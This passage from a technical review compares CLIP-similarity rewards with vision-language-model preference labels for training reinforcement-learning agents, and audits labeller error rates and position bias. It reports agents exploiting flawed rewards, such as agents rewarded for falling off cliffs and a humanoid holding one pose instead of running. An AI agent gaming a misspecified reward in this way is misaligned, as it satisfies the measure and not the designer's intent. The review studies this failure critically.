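| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
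| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Fine-tuning on robot recordings accounts for most of the improvement, and the choice of loss matters a lot. CLIP's loss matches only the last frame of a video to the sentence, which left the similarities between earlier frames and the sentence erratic. Fine-tuning also requires someone to supply captioned recordings from the target environment, rather than just a single goal sentence.

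### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Embedding-based rewards typically fail by giving a high score to behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. Müller and Kudenko describe such rewards as very noisy and often poorly aligned with what the designer wants. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, show where some of the noise comes from. They used CLIP to embed images of five Meta-World tasks, each from three camera positions, and found that the embeddings clustered by camera position rather than task. During a successful attempt at pressing a button, the reward fluctuated and sometimes fell as the arm got closer to the button.

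Some of the errors come from the way CLIP represents text. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP typically gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly the same embedding. Even large models of this type are unreliable at matching attributes to objects and at spatial relations, which the paper attributes partly to the use of a single vector for a whole image or sentence. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) lists conditions for a good shared embedding space, including that images of the same objects in different arrangements must not have identical embeddings. Robot tasks often depend on this distinction, such as whether a cube is beside a hole or in it.

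In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested these weaknesses on recordings of agents. They reversed recordings, negated instructions, swapped the order of two subtasks and cut one of them out. The recordings no longer matched the instructions, but the pairs still received high similarity scores. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore be rewarded for only picking up the tool.

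### False positives and false negatives

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives (rewards for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction) do more harm than false negatives (missing rewards for behaviour that does).

Intermediate rewards can greatly speed up learning. Without them, an agent searches more or less at random, and a random walk needs about *D*² steps to cover a distance *D*. If intermediate rewards divide the distance into ten equal stretches, the walk takes about 10 × (*D*/10)² steps, a tenth as many. The speedup depends on the rewards marking real progress.

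The next step treats the added reward as an estimate *h*(*s*) of the return the agent can still earn from state *s*. A result from earlier work limits how much performance the agent can lose through a poor estimate. The limit is

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge 1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right).$$

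*V*\* is the best achievable return, *Ṽ*\* is the best return once the estimate is part of the reward, and a higher β means the agent relies less on the estimate. The first sum grows when *h* is too low in states that the best policy π\* visits. The second grows when *h* is too high in states that the agent's own policy π visits. If *h* is suitably cautious everywhere, the second sum cannot be positive. A single false positive breaks that condition, and the agent will tend to return to the state where it occurs because the reward there is high.

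This is an upper limit, so a false positive may do no damage in practice. A cautious reward isn't necessarily useful, since a reward of zero everywhere meets the condition but gives the agent nothing to learn from.

To test whether false positives do more harm than missing rewards, Huang and colleagues built two artificial reward functions from the true subgoals. One left out a percentage of the rewards. The other kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives hurt the agents more. However, equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of errors. On a map with ten subgoals and 1,000 locations, a setting of 20% would remove two rewards in one version and add 200 in the other. The experiment therefore shows that many small false positives can do more harm than a few missing rewards, but not that one false positive is worse than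 one false negative.

More direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who added real similarity rewards to the sparse rewards of three games: the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Although they had first fine-tuned the encoders on expert play, the agents did worse in all three games than agents without any added reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents with added rewards received them even for falling off cliffs.

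The proposed correction, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold derived from correct examples. It also reduces the reward for instructions that pass the threshold too often:

$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q\,] - p,\; 0\right),$$

where *q̂* is the threshold and *p* is the share of steps on which the instruction passed it under the previous policy. If the encoder detected "climbing the ladder" on 30% of steps, for example, the reward for it would drop from 1 to 0.7.

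The table gives scores for Pixl2R, one of the study's two reward models. Pixl2R evaluates only the current image. Higher scores are better. The novelty reward is a separate method that encourages exploration without using language.

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
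| Similarity with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the Minigrid score but lowered the Crafter score, which was already below that of agents with no added reward. *Montezuma's Revenge* was the only environment where the corrected similarity reward added much to what a novelty reward achieved alone. Zhou and colleagues judge that BiMI has not solved the problem of false positives, although they don't include BiMI in their main comparison.

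Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards and long sequences of steps, which may exaggerate the harm. On a shorter task, rewarding partial progress can help an agent explore. For example, giving a humanoid some reward for crouching may help it learn to kneel.

### Reward-Zero

A more recent design uses similarity as a supplement to a reward that a person has written. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score each image *s* by

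$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos(s, \text{goal text}) - 0.3\,\cos(s, s_0),$$

where *s*₀ is the first image of the episode. The second term is a baseline penalty, which lowers the score of images that still look like the start.

Before training any agents, the researchers checked whether the score rises as a task progresses. They took images at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from six successful episodes, giving 18 steps from one image to the next. The score rose on 13 of them (72%). If each step were a coin flip, the score would rise on at least 13 about one time in twenty. The score was higher at the end than at the start in all six episodes, but rose at every step in only two.

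Large movements, such as a drawer opening, were easiest to detect. In the peg-insertion task, the peg is about seven pixels long in CLIP's input image, which is too small for the encoder to track its progress into the hole.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues had a small VLM describe each image and compared the description with the goal. The best version ordered 12 of the 18 steps correctly, one fewer than CLIP, but took about two seconds per image, while CLIP took about 5 milliseconds. The CLIP score therefore has a much clearer advantage in speed than in accuracy.

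The baseline penalty rewards any visible change from the first image, so it could itself produce false positives. For example, an agent that knocks the cube off the table also changes the image. This test could not reveal the weakness because it contained no failed episodes, and in a successful episode most changes are progress.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with the similarity score added to a hand-written dense reward. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a target, these agents learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with the hand-written reward alone. The hand-written reward already guided the robot toward the target, which limits the damage a misleading similarity score can do.

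## Training runs that compare the two kinds of reward

The agents in the Reward-Zero experiments also received a hand-written reward, so their results cannot show how similarity scores compare with a labeller's answers. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 by training groups of agents on seven simulated tasks and changing only the reward between groups.

### Seven tasks with the same learner

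One task was CartPole. Three came from Meta-World: opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three came from SoftGym, a simulator for soft materials and liquids: folding a cloth along its diagonal, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. All agents learned with SAC under the same settings. Wang and colleagues ran the training five times per task with each of these rewards:

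| Reward | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | A VLM compares pairs of images, and a network learns from its answers |
| VLM score | The same VLM rates single images from 0 to 1, and a network learns to predict the ratings |
| CLIP, BLIP-2 | Cosine similarity between the current image and the goal sentence |
| RoboCLIP | Similarity between a video of the attempt and the goal sentence (Meta-World only) |
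| Ground-truth labels | The environment's own reward decides each comparison |

Agents trained on the two image-similarity rewards, CLIP and the newer BLIP-2, solved only CartPole. RoboCLIP did poorly on all three Meta-World tasks, as it had when its developers used a sentence instead of a demonstration. On the water task, RL-VLM-F's agents delivered the glass without spilling any water, while agents trained on the competing rewards either left the glass where it was or spilled a lot.

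RL-VLM-F also matched or beat ground-truth labels on every task except folding the cloth, so the VLM's mistakes did the agents little harm on the other six. Gemini-Pro had performed poorly on the cloth task, so the researchers switched to GPT-4V, whose usage quota limited them to 500 queries, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 on the other tasks. Either the quality of the labels or their small number could explain the shortfall.

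Agents trained on ground-truth labels could be a weak baseline, so Wang and colleagues also compared RL-VLM-F with agents trained directly on each environment's hand-written reward. RL-VLM-F reached similar final performance on most tasks.

### Rewards along a successful attempt

Wang and colleagues plotted the rewards along an expert's attempt at each Meta-World task. A good reward should rise as the drawer opens or the ball approaches the goal. RL-VLM-F's reward followed progress more closely than the VLM, CLIP or BLIP-2 scores, but it was still noisy, with many small dips. It peaked at the point of greatest progress for the drawer and the ball, but not for the cube. The agents still learned to sweep the cube, so a reward can be useful without being accurate at every step.

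The plots make the learned rewards look somewhat better than they are. Each learned-reward curve averages three reward models from separate training runs, which removes some of the noise that an agent would encounter. CLIP doesn't change between runs, so averaging cannot smooth its curve. Like the Reward-Zero check, the plots leave out failed attempts.

### Scores and comparisons from the same VLM

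RL-VLM-F differs from CLIP in both the model it uses and its use of comparisons. The VLM-score reward isolates the effect of comparisons. It uses the same VLM, goal sentence, number of queries and type of reward network as RL-VLM-F, but the VLM rates one image instead of choosing between two. Wang and colleagues found that comparisons worked better on all seven tasks, so a more capable model cannot fully explain RL-VLM-F's success.

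The drawer task suggests how the scores failed. The reward learned from them stayed at zero throughout the expert's attempt. Wang and colleagues think the VLM rated most training images 0, so the network kept its error low by predicting 0 for everything. If 95 of 100 images are rated 0 and the rest are rated 1, a network that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.05.

Comparisons discourage this shortcut. A network that gives every image the same reward predicts a probability of ½ for every pair, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per pair. It can lower that loss only by giving the images different rewards. A labeller can also rank a drawer that is open by a centimetre above a closed one, even if both should be rated close to 0.

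Changing the training method can prevent the same collapse without comparisons, as Luu and colleagues showed in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate behaviour using a few categories, such as bad, average and good. With standard training, the network again tended to predict the most common category. To prevent this, they included every category in each training batch, gave rare categories more weight, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels.

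The tests of these ratings covered the three Meta-World tasks and four types of household task in ALFRED, a simulator where an agent follows written instructions in a kitchen. With the same number of queries, ratings and comparisons worked about equally well for opening the drawer, and ratings worked better on the other six. In ALFRED, agents trained on comparisons learned almost nothing. The budget of 1,500 queries was split across 20 tasks, which left only 75 comparisons for each.

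This weakens the case for comparisons themselves. The poor results of the raw scores in 2024 were probably due as much to how the network learned from them as to what the VLM was asked. The newer test isn't neutral either, since the ratings benefited from several training improvements that the comparisons did not receive.

### Web pages, Wordle, NetHack and robots

In October 2024, Klissarov and colleagues extended the question beyond robots. They tested four domains:

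- MiniWob-Hard, five difficult tasks on web pages, including ticking the right boxes and playing tic-tac-toe
- Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word from coloured hints
- NetHack
- the three Meta-World tasks from the RL-VLM-F experiments

The agents received no reward from the environment. In three of the methods, a foundation model compared observations, scored them from 0 to 5, or wrote code to compute the reward. The fourth method used the cosine similarity between an observation and the goal text as the reward. Llama 3 judged text, and PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, judged the Meta-World images. The results are averages over ten training runs.

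Only comparisons produced useful rewards in all four domains, and embeddings performed worst. Direct scores did almost as well as comparisons on the web tasks, which are short and vary little, but did much worse than comparisons in NetHack.

How well program code worked as a reward depended on how much help the model had. On Meta-World, code that GPT-4o wrote for camera images led to a success rate of 79% if the model had seen an expert demonstration, and 0% if it hadn't. When the code used the robot's state instead of images, the rate was 76% if the model had background knowledge about the environment, and 5% if it didn't. Rewards learned from PaliGemma's comparisons led to a success rate of 72% from images alone.

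The method can still work poorly if the labeller is weak. On the sweeping task, agents trained on PaliGemma's comparisons had a success rate of only 15%. Klissarov and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma on about 100 images of the task captioned by GPT-4o, and the agents improved substantially.

The Meta-World prompt is also unusual for a comparison method because the labeller judges whether each image in turn satisfies the task, rather than which of the two is better. Side-by-side inspection therefore cannot explain why comparisons worked there. As in the RL-VLM-F experiments, some of the benefit may come from fitting a network to relative judgements.

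In Wordle, the researchers checked the comparison reward against a nearly optimal player they had coded. They estimated how well this player would do from each position, and the estimates correlated almost perfectly with the reward. An agent trained on such a reward learns whether a guess was good without waiting for the end of the game.

### Newer labellers and the results that favour embeddings

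Later experiments have not always reproduced the full gap found in the RL-VLM-F experiments. Luu and colleagues repeated the Meta-World runs using Gemini 1.5 Pro. CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than Wang and colleagues had reported, and RL-VLM-F did worse on the soccer task. Success rates with the similarity rewards still rose and fell throughout training.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared CLIP with RL-VLM-F again, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the labeller. The table gives success rates from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs. The last four tasks are in Minecraft.

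| Task | CLIP similarity | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straightening a rope | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soccer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sweeping a cube | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Moving a glass of water | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fighting a spider | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Shearing a sheep | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Milking a cow | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Hunting a cow | 0.02 | 0.29 |

CLIP tied with RL-VLM-F on three tasks, including two it had failed to solve in 2024. It scored slightly higher at fighting the spider, but this is not evidence of an advantage because RL-VLM-F's result on that task has a margin of ±0.36. On milking a cow, CLIP did about as well as the detailed hand-written reward, which reached 0.38.

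These figures probably make CLIP look more dependable than it is. Chen and colleagues report the best saved policy from each run, chosen by its true success rate over five episodes. This favours rewards that cause performance to fluctuate, since a brief success counts as much as a lasting one.

The average and spread of the drawer result are consistent with one run that always succeeded and two that never did. But when the researchers used CLIP to label pairs of drawer images, it was correct only 7% of the time. A reward that consistently prefers the wrong image is unlikely to have taught the agent to open the drawer, so the agent may have had the successful policy only briefly during training.

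With three runs per method, chance is also hard to rule out. If two rewards are equally good, all three runs with the first will still beat all three with the second in one case out of 20. With five runs each, as in the original experiments, a clean sweep by the first would happen in one case out of 252.

Fine-tuning the encoder on Minecraft videos did not make similarity rewards work well in Minecraft. The fine-tuned version of CLIP, MineCLIP, did worse than ordinary CLIP on three of the four tasks. However, Chen and colleagues left out the step in MineCLIP's original training procedure where the agent imitates its own successful attempts.

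The most favourable results for embeddings come from experiments without a labeller. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues added similarity scores to the environment's reward. On ten Meta-World tasks, the average success rate was 44% with the environment's reward alone, 47% with CLIP scores for single images and 51% with RoboCLIP. Their method, which scores videos from several camera angles, reached 54%. The differences are small given only five runs per task.

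The effects were larger on humanoid tasks. Scoring single images raised the average return on a balancing task from 257 to 654 but reduced it on a running task from 648 to 15. Running requires the humanoid to alternate its legs, but a score for single images rewards it for holding the one pose that looks most like running.

### Comparisons built from embeddings

One experiment in *MVR* keeps the embedding model fixed and changes only how the reward network learns from it. The network takes the robot's state as input. In one version it learns to predict the similarity score *ψ* of each video. In the other it learns from pairs, with the target

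$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\psi_1-\psi_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with similarity scores in place of summed rewards. The version that learned from pairs gave better results on the humanoid tasks.

The pairs add no information, because their targets come from the same scores. The cross-entropy loss for a pair is lowest when the difference between the two predicted rewards equals ψ₁ − ψ₂. A network that fitted all the data perfectly would therefore learn the same reward from the pairs as from the scores, apart from a constant. The advantage of pairs must come from how an imperfect network learns. Luo and colleagues argue that a robot's joint angles are a poor basis for predicting scores that also depend on colours and camera position, and that pairs make it easier to ignore these details.

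This supports the idea that relative judgements are easier to learn from, even when they come from an embedding model. It also means that some of RL-VLM-F's lead over CLIP may not come from the VLM.

### Unequal conditions

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the VLM could answer up to 20,000 queries about images from a single Meta-World run, while CLIP received no labels for the task, only a sentence. The reward network can average out mistakes in the labels, whereas any error in CLIP's score goes directly to the agent. If the VLM gives a wrong answer about one image of a half-open drawer, for example, its answers about similar images can correct the reward.

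The encoders were also much smaller than the labellers. For the text-based domains, Klissarov and colleagues used a MiniLM sentence encoder with three layers, while the labeller was Llama 3. Such an encoder learns to recognise sentences with similar meanings, which is of little use in Wordle, where a good guess doesn't resemble a description of the goal. In Minecraft and on the robot tasks, Chen and colleagues used a CLIP model with 430 million parameters, less than half the size of the one in *MVR*. The encoder's size can decide the outcome. In *VLM-RM*, the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest encoder.

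Researchers also put more effort into choosing the labeller than the encoder. Wang and colleagues replaced Gemini-Pro when it failed on the cloth task. Chen and colleagues tested eight generative VLMs against ground-truth labels before choosing Gemini 2.0 Flash, and selected prompts in the same way, but they tried only one general-purpose CLIP encoder. Someone with a new task and no ground truth would have to check a sample of labels by hand to choose a labeller or prompt this way.

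The wording of the goal can favour either kind of reward. For the sweeping task, Wang and colleagues gave the labeller a measure of progress, while CLIP's sentence described only the finished task. They did write CLIP's goals as descriptions, such as "The drawer is opened." Luu and colleagues instead gave CLIP the original ALFRED commands, although Baumli and colleagues had found that descriptions work better. Klissarov and colleagues used the same goal text for all methods.

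Using the same learner settings doesn't guarantee a fair test either, because the two rewards can differ in scale. Chen and colleagues used CLIP's raw cosine similarity as the reward. If it ranges from 0.24 to 0.28 during a task, failure and success differ by only 0.04, whereas a reward network with a tanh output can produce a difference of 2. SAC's bonus for varied actions may outweigh a difference as small as 0.04, so rescaling the cosine might have improved CLIP's results.

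Wang and colleagues changed the Meta-World scenes by hiding the robot arm, starting the gripper near the object and moving the camera so that the object was near the centre. Ni and colleagues later hid the grippers in SoftGym as well. All the image-based rewards in the 2024 experiments used the same altered scenes, except RoboCLIP, whose images still showed the arm, so these changes alone cannot explain CLIP's poor results. But they do make the tasks easier than they would be for an ordinary robot.

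However, Wang and colleagues chose the camera view to give the VLM good images. CLIP might have needed different changes, such as the realistic textures that helped VLM-RM. These comparisons with a labeller also left out the humanoid pose tasks on which VLM-RM succeeded.

### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would vary the model and the form of its answers separately:

| Model | Reward from scores | Reward from comparisons |
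|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | CLIP similarity | Pairs ordered by CLIP similarity |
| Generative VLM | Ratings of single images | RL-VLM-F |

Training agents on both scores and comparisons from each model would separate the effect of using comparisons from the effect of the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested every combination except comparisons based on CLIP, which are easy to produce by labelling the image with the higher similarity as the better one. *VLP* (2025) describes a test in which agents were trained on scores from CLIP, LIV and other embedding models, and also on labels computed from those scores. Ghosh and colleagues also use embeddings to label pairs, but correct some of the labels with a more reliable source.

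If CLIP gave a half-open drawer a higher score than an open one, a network trained on CLIP's comparisons would learn the same mistake. The network could smooth out irregular errors and spread the rewards over a wider range, but it could not add information that CLIP lacks. If agents trained on these comparisons performed nearly as well as RL-VLM-F, the noise and scale of CLIP's rewards would explain most of its disadvantage. If they still failed, the encoder would be the more likely cause.

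The baselines of Ni and colleagues resemble this design, but they use CLIP for scores and LIV for comparisons, so both the model and the form of the answers differ. Their method did better than all the baselines, but it adds reward code written by a language model, so its results cannot settle the question.

The researchers would also need to train a separate reward network for the scores, using the same images as for the comparisons, and give both methods a similar range of rewards. They should put equal effort into choosing prompts and camera views for both models. The tasks should include humanoid poses as well as objects, with the robot visible and in its normal starting position. The researchers should report the last policy from each run, or choose one by a rule that doesn't use the true reward. Ten runs per method would make the differences easier to trust.

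The test would be more informative with current encoders and labellers, but recent work has partly moved on to other baselines. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (October 2026) compares its method in simulation with five specially trained reward models, not with plain CLIP similarity. One, Robo-Reward, predicts a progress score from 1 to 5. Another, Robometer, adds comparisons between attempts to this kind of training, which improves its estimates of progress.

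## Audits of how often AI labellers are wrong

Researchers audit an AI labeller by comparing a sample of its answers with ground-truth labels to estimate how often it is wrong. Training runs can show that a labeller is good enough for a task, but they don't measure its error rate. That rate can change considerably depending on how researchers define "better", which pairs they include and how they treat undecided answers.

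### Choosing the ground truth

Müller and Kudenko used a ground-truth rule in which even a tiny difference in the object's distance to its goal outweighs a large difference in the gripper's position. Suppose that in one image a microwave door is 10 cm from its open position and the gripper is 2 cm from the handle. In another, the door is 9.9 cm from its open position, but the gripper is 30 cm from the handle. The second image is better under this rule because the door is a millimetre closer to its open position.

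Müller and Kudenko also wrote a dense reward for the same kitchen that adds the two distances. The first image scores better under this reward, with a total of 12 cm against 39.9 cm for the second. A labeller that picks the first image is therefore right under the dense reward but wrong under the study's other rule.

Sometimes the image lacks the information needed to label a pair correctly. A single fixed camera loses depth, and Müller and Kudenko note that a VLM may therefore be unable to match the ground truth on some pairs. Wang and colleagues took their ground truth from each environment's own reward, which in the sweeping task includes a term for grasping the cube. The robot arm was transparent in the images, so the VLM couldn't see whether the gripper held the cube. Some of the labels counted as errors on this task may be due to this missing information.

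### Close pairs and distant pairs

Wang and colleagues sorted pairs of images into ten groups by how much the two images differed in task progress. As the difference grew, the VLM was generally right more often and wrong or undecided less often. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening the drawer and moving the soccer ball. On every task, correct labels outnumbered incorrect ones.

A labeller's overall error rate therefore depends on the share of close pairs. A labeller that is wrong on 40% of close pairs and 5% of distant ones has an overall error rate of 22.5% if half the pairs are close, and 33% if 80% are. An untrained agent that rarely moves the drawer produces mostly close pairs, so a labeller may make more mistakes early in training than in an audit of successful attempts.

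### Ten thousand comparisons per task

Müller and Kudenko published a larger audit in June 2026. For each of seven tasks, they ran an expert policy for up to 50 steps, long enough to reach the goal, and collected 100 images. They paired every image with every image, including itself, in both orders, which gave 10,000 comparisons per task. The labellers were two small open models: Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for the simulated kitchen.

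| Task | Labeller | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Opening a window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Opening a drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Opening a door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Opening a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
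| Turning on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
| Flipping a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

The accuracy column leaves out "no preference" answers. A labeller that always chose the first image would score 49.5%. It would be right in one of the two orders for each of the 4,950 pairs of different images, and wrong on the 100 comparisons of an image with itself, where the correct answer is "no difference".

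On the drawer and door tasks, Ovis2 did no better than this. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer and the plain black door with its odd handle may look unlike anything in the model's training data. Accuracy was higher in the kitchen, even though it is full of distracting objects. Qwen3-VL's prompt, unlike Ovis2's, also spelled out the rule behind the ground truth, so these results don't show that Qwen3-VL is the better labeller.

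The 10,000 comparisons are also less evidence than they seem, because the 100 images come from only two attempts at each Meta-World task and three or four at each kitchen task. The drawer starts in a different position each time, so two other attempts might have produced a noticeably different error rate.

Müller and Kudenko propose that a low number of "no preference" answers could indicate accurate labels, which would be useful because counting them doesn't require ground truth. Their kitchen results only partly support this. Qwen3-VL was undecided more often about the microwave than about the burner, yet it labelled the microwave more accurately.

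### Position bias

On each of its four tasks, Ovis2 chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers.

The published counts also give a lower bound on Ovis2's accuracy when position did not decide its answer. Whenever Ovis2 chose the same image in both orders, exactly one of its two answers was "first image". It gave 639 "first image" answers on the window task, so it was consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, or 13%. On every other pair, swapping the images reversed its choice, so one answer was right and the other wrong. If every pair were inconsistent, Ovis2 would have given 4,950 correct answers. It gave about 5,470, so the consistent pairs it got right must outnumber those it got wrong by about 520. Since there were at most 639 consistent pairs, it got at least 90% of them right.

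The same calculation for the button task gives at most 1,906 consistent pairs, at least 76% of them right. But on the drawer task, Ovis2's consistent answers were wrong more often than right. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers would have doubled the number of queries and produced only a few labels, which would have been good for the window task but mostly wrong for the drawer task.

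The order of the options also sways AI judges outside robotics. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), models compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. They preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeating a question in the same order mostly produced the same answer, so asking several times would not have exposed the bias. The researchers averaged the two orders, which gave a human win rate of 37.9%.

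*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four language models each judge 1,200 pairs in both orders and required them to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most stable judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for the least stable, DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that guessed at random would reverse its verdict on 50% of pairs, so the reversal rate alone cannot separate position bias from guessing. Guessing is not a plausible explanation for Ovis2's results on the window task, because it reversed its verdict on at least 87% of pairs and chose the second position 94% of the time.

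The direction of the bias varies too. The video judges favoured the first position and Ovis2 the second, so a designer can't correct for the bias without testing the labeller in use. The effect of the bias on training depends on how the program orders the images. The formula Li and colleagues use for label error omits position bias because it assumes that a mistake is equally likely in either order.

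### Which pairs the models get wrong

Li and colleagues published their own audit in January 2026, using three sizes of the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL. The label error rates were:

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Moving a soccer ball into a goal | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |

They attribute the mistakes either to similarity between the two images or to the VLM misreading the scene. In a published example of similarity, the pole leans left in one image and right in the other at almost the same angle, and the VLM chose the wrong one. In a soccer example of misreading, the ball was already in the goal, but the VLM described it as out of view and chose the other image.

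The link with similarity matches the trend Wang and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues support it with examples instead of counting errors at each level of difference.

A larger model almost eliminated mistakes with the pole, where the labeller only has to compare two angles. The soccer task also requires the labeller to judge depth and attend to a ball that the goal may partly hide, and even the largest model was wrong on nearly a third of the pairs. Its labels were better than the middle-sized model's, but the agent trained on them had a lower return (85, compared with 301), and neither agent solved the task. Li and colleagues did only one training run with each of the larger models, so the difference in return could be chance.

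### Eight labellers on the same ten tasks

Chen and colleagues tested eight VLMs on 100 pairs per task, half with each correct answer. The table converts their accuracies into error rates.

| Labeller | Average error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32% | 19% | 40% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 37% | 21% | 47% |
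| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 37% | 24% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 41% | 15% | 50% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 47% | 31% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 46% | 50% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate overall, though it came first on only six of the ten tasks. Its average error rate was a little below the 20% to 30% reported for PLARE, a 2025 method that learns from fixed datasets. Phi-3.5-Vision was wrong on 10% of pairs for milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft, while Gemini was wrong on 20% or more. With 100 pairs per task, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

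Across model families, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how accurately a model labels. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, was less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion. On seven tasks Gemma 3 scored exactly 50%, which is what a labeller gets by giving the same answer to every pair. An audit like this takes little work and can identify such a labeller before training begins.

Chen and colleagues measured error rates for Qwen2.5-VL 7B of 50% on the pole task and 45% on the soccer task, close to the 46% that Li and colleagues found for the same model on each task. A model's error rate on a task can therefore carry over to different images, at least when the model is near chance.

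### Larger labellers and adapted ones

For Motif, Klissarov and colleagues labelled the NetHack messages with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained agents on each set of labels, combined with the game's own reward for reaching the third dungeon level. Agents trained on the larger models' labels succeeded more often. Success rates are only indirect evidence of label accuracy, and they do not show how many more comparisons the largest model labelled correctly.

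A labeller also needs knowledge of the task. Before choosing Llama 2, the researchers tested models' knowledge of NetHack. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 described the game, its goal and its history in detail, while an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrongly called it a first-person shooter. This test takes a minute and can rule out a very poor labeller, but a model that can describe a game may still misjudge the game's messages.

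Klissarov and colleagues ranked messages by the reward learned from Llama 2's labels and noticed a general bias towards longer ones. A long message about nothing important could therefore score too high. The size of the effect is unclear. Longer messages in NetHack often report more events, so some of the preference may be justified, and several of the lowest-ranked messages are also long.

Adapting a small labeller to the task can help where its general knowledge is insufficient, as it did with PaliGemma on the sweeping task. PaliGemma's labels led to a success rate of only 15%, so Klissarov and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring the model's perplexity on captions of images from the task. The perplexity was 16, meaning the model was about as uncertain of each next piece of text as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options. This check requires captions but no ground-truth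 labels.

PaliGemma kept nearly all of its general ability on four standard tests of visual reasoning after fine-tuning on about 100 captioned images, and it improved on one of them, AI2D. Klissarov and colleagues measured the benefit by the agents' success, so it is unclear how far the label error rate fell. The method also assumes that a stronger model can describe the scene correctly, and a designer might then prefer to use that model as the labeller. Adapting a small model makes more sense when a training run needs many thousands of labels.

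### Evidence on newer models

No published audit of comparisons appears to cover the frontier models of late 2026, and most of the measured error rates are for older or much smaller labellers. *Robometer* (2026) reports one of the more recent tests, in which GPT-5-mini compared the final frames of two robot attempts, in the style of RL-VLM-F. On 500 comparisons per dataset, the paper's own trained reward model had a higher average accuracy than GPT-5-mini, by 27.0% for attempts of different quality and by 32.4% for attempts at different tasks.

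Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, these gains imply a minimum failure rate for GPT-5-mini. If the percentages are relative, it failed on at least 21% of the quality comparisons and 24% of the task comparisons. If they are percentage points, it failed on at least 27% and 32%. A final frame may not show what happened earlier in an attempt, so some of the failures may come from the choice of image rather than from the model.

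Newer models can be less accurate than older ones. In the *RoboReward* tests, models rated attempts from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and the later GPT-5.2 by 0.89. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it, so ranking the two by score would have produced a wrong label.

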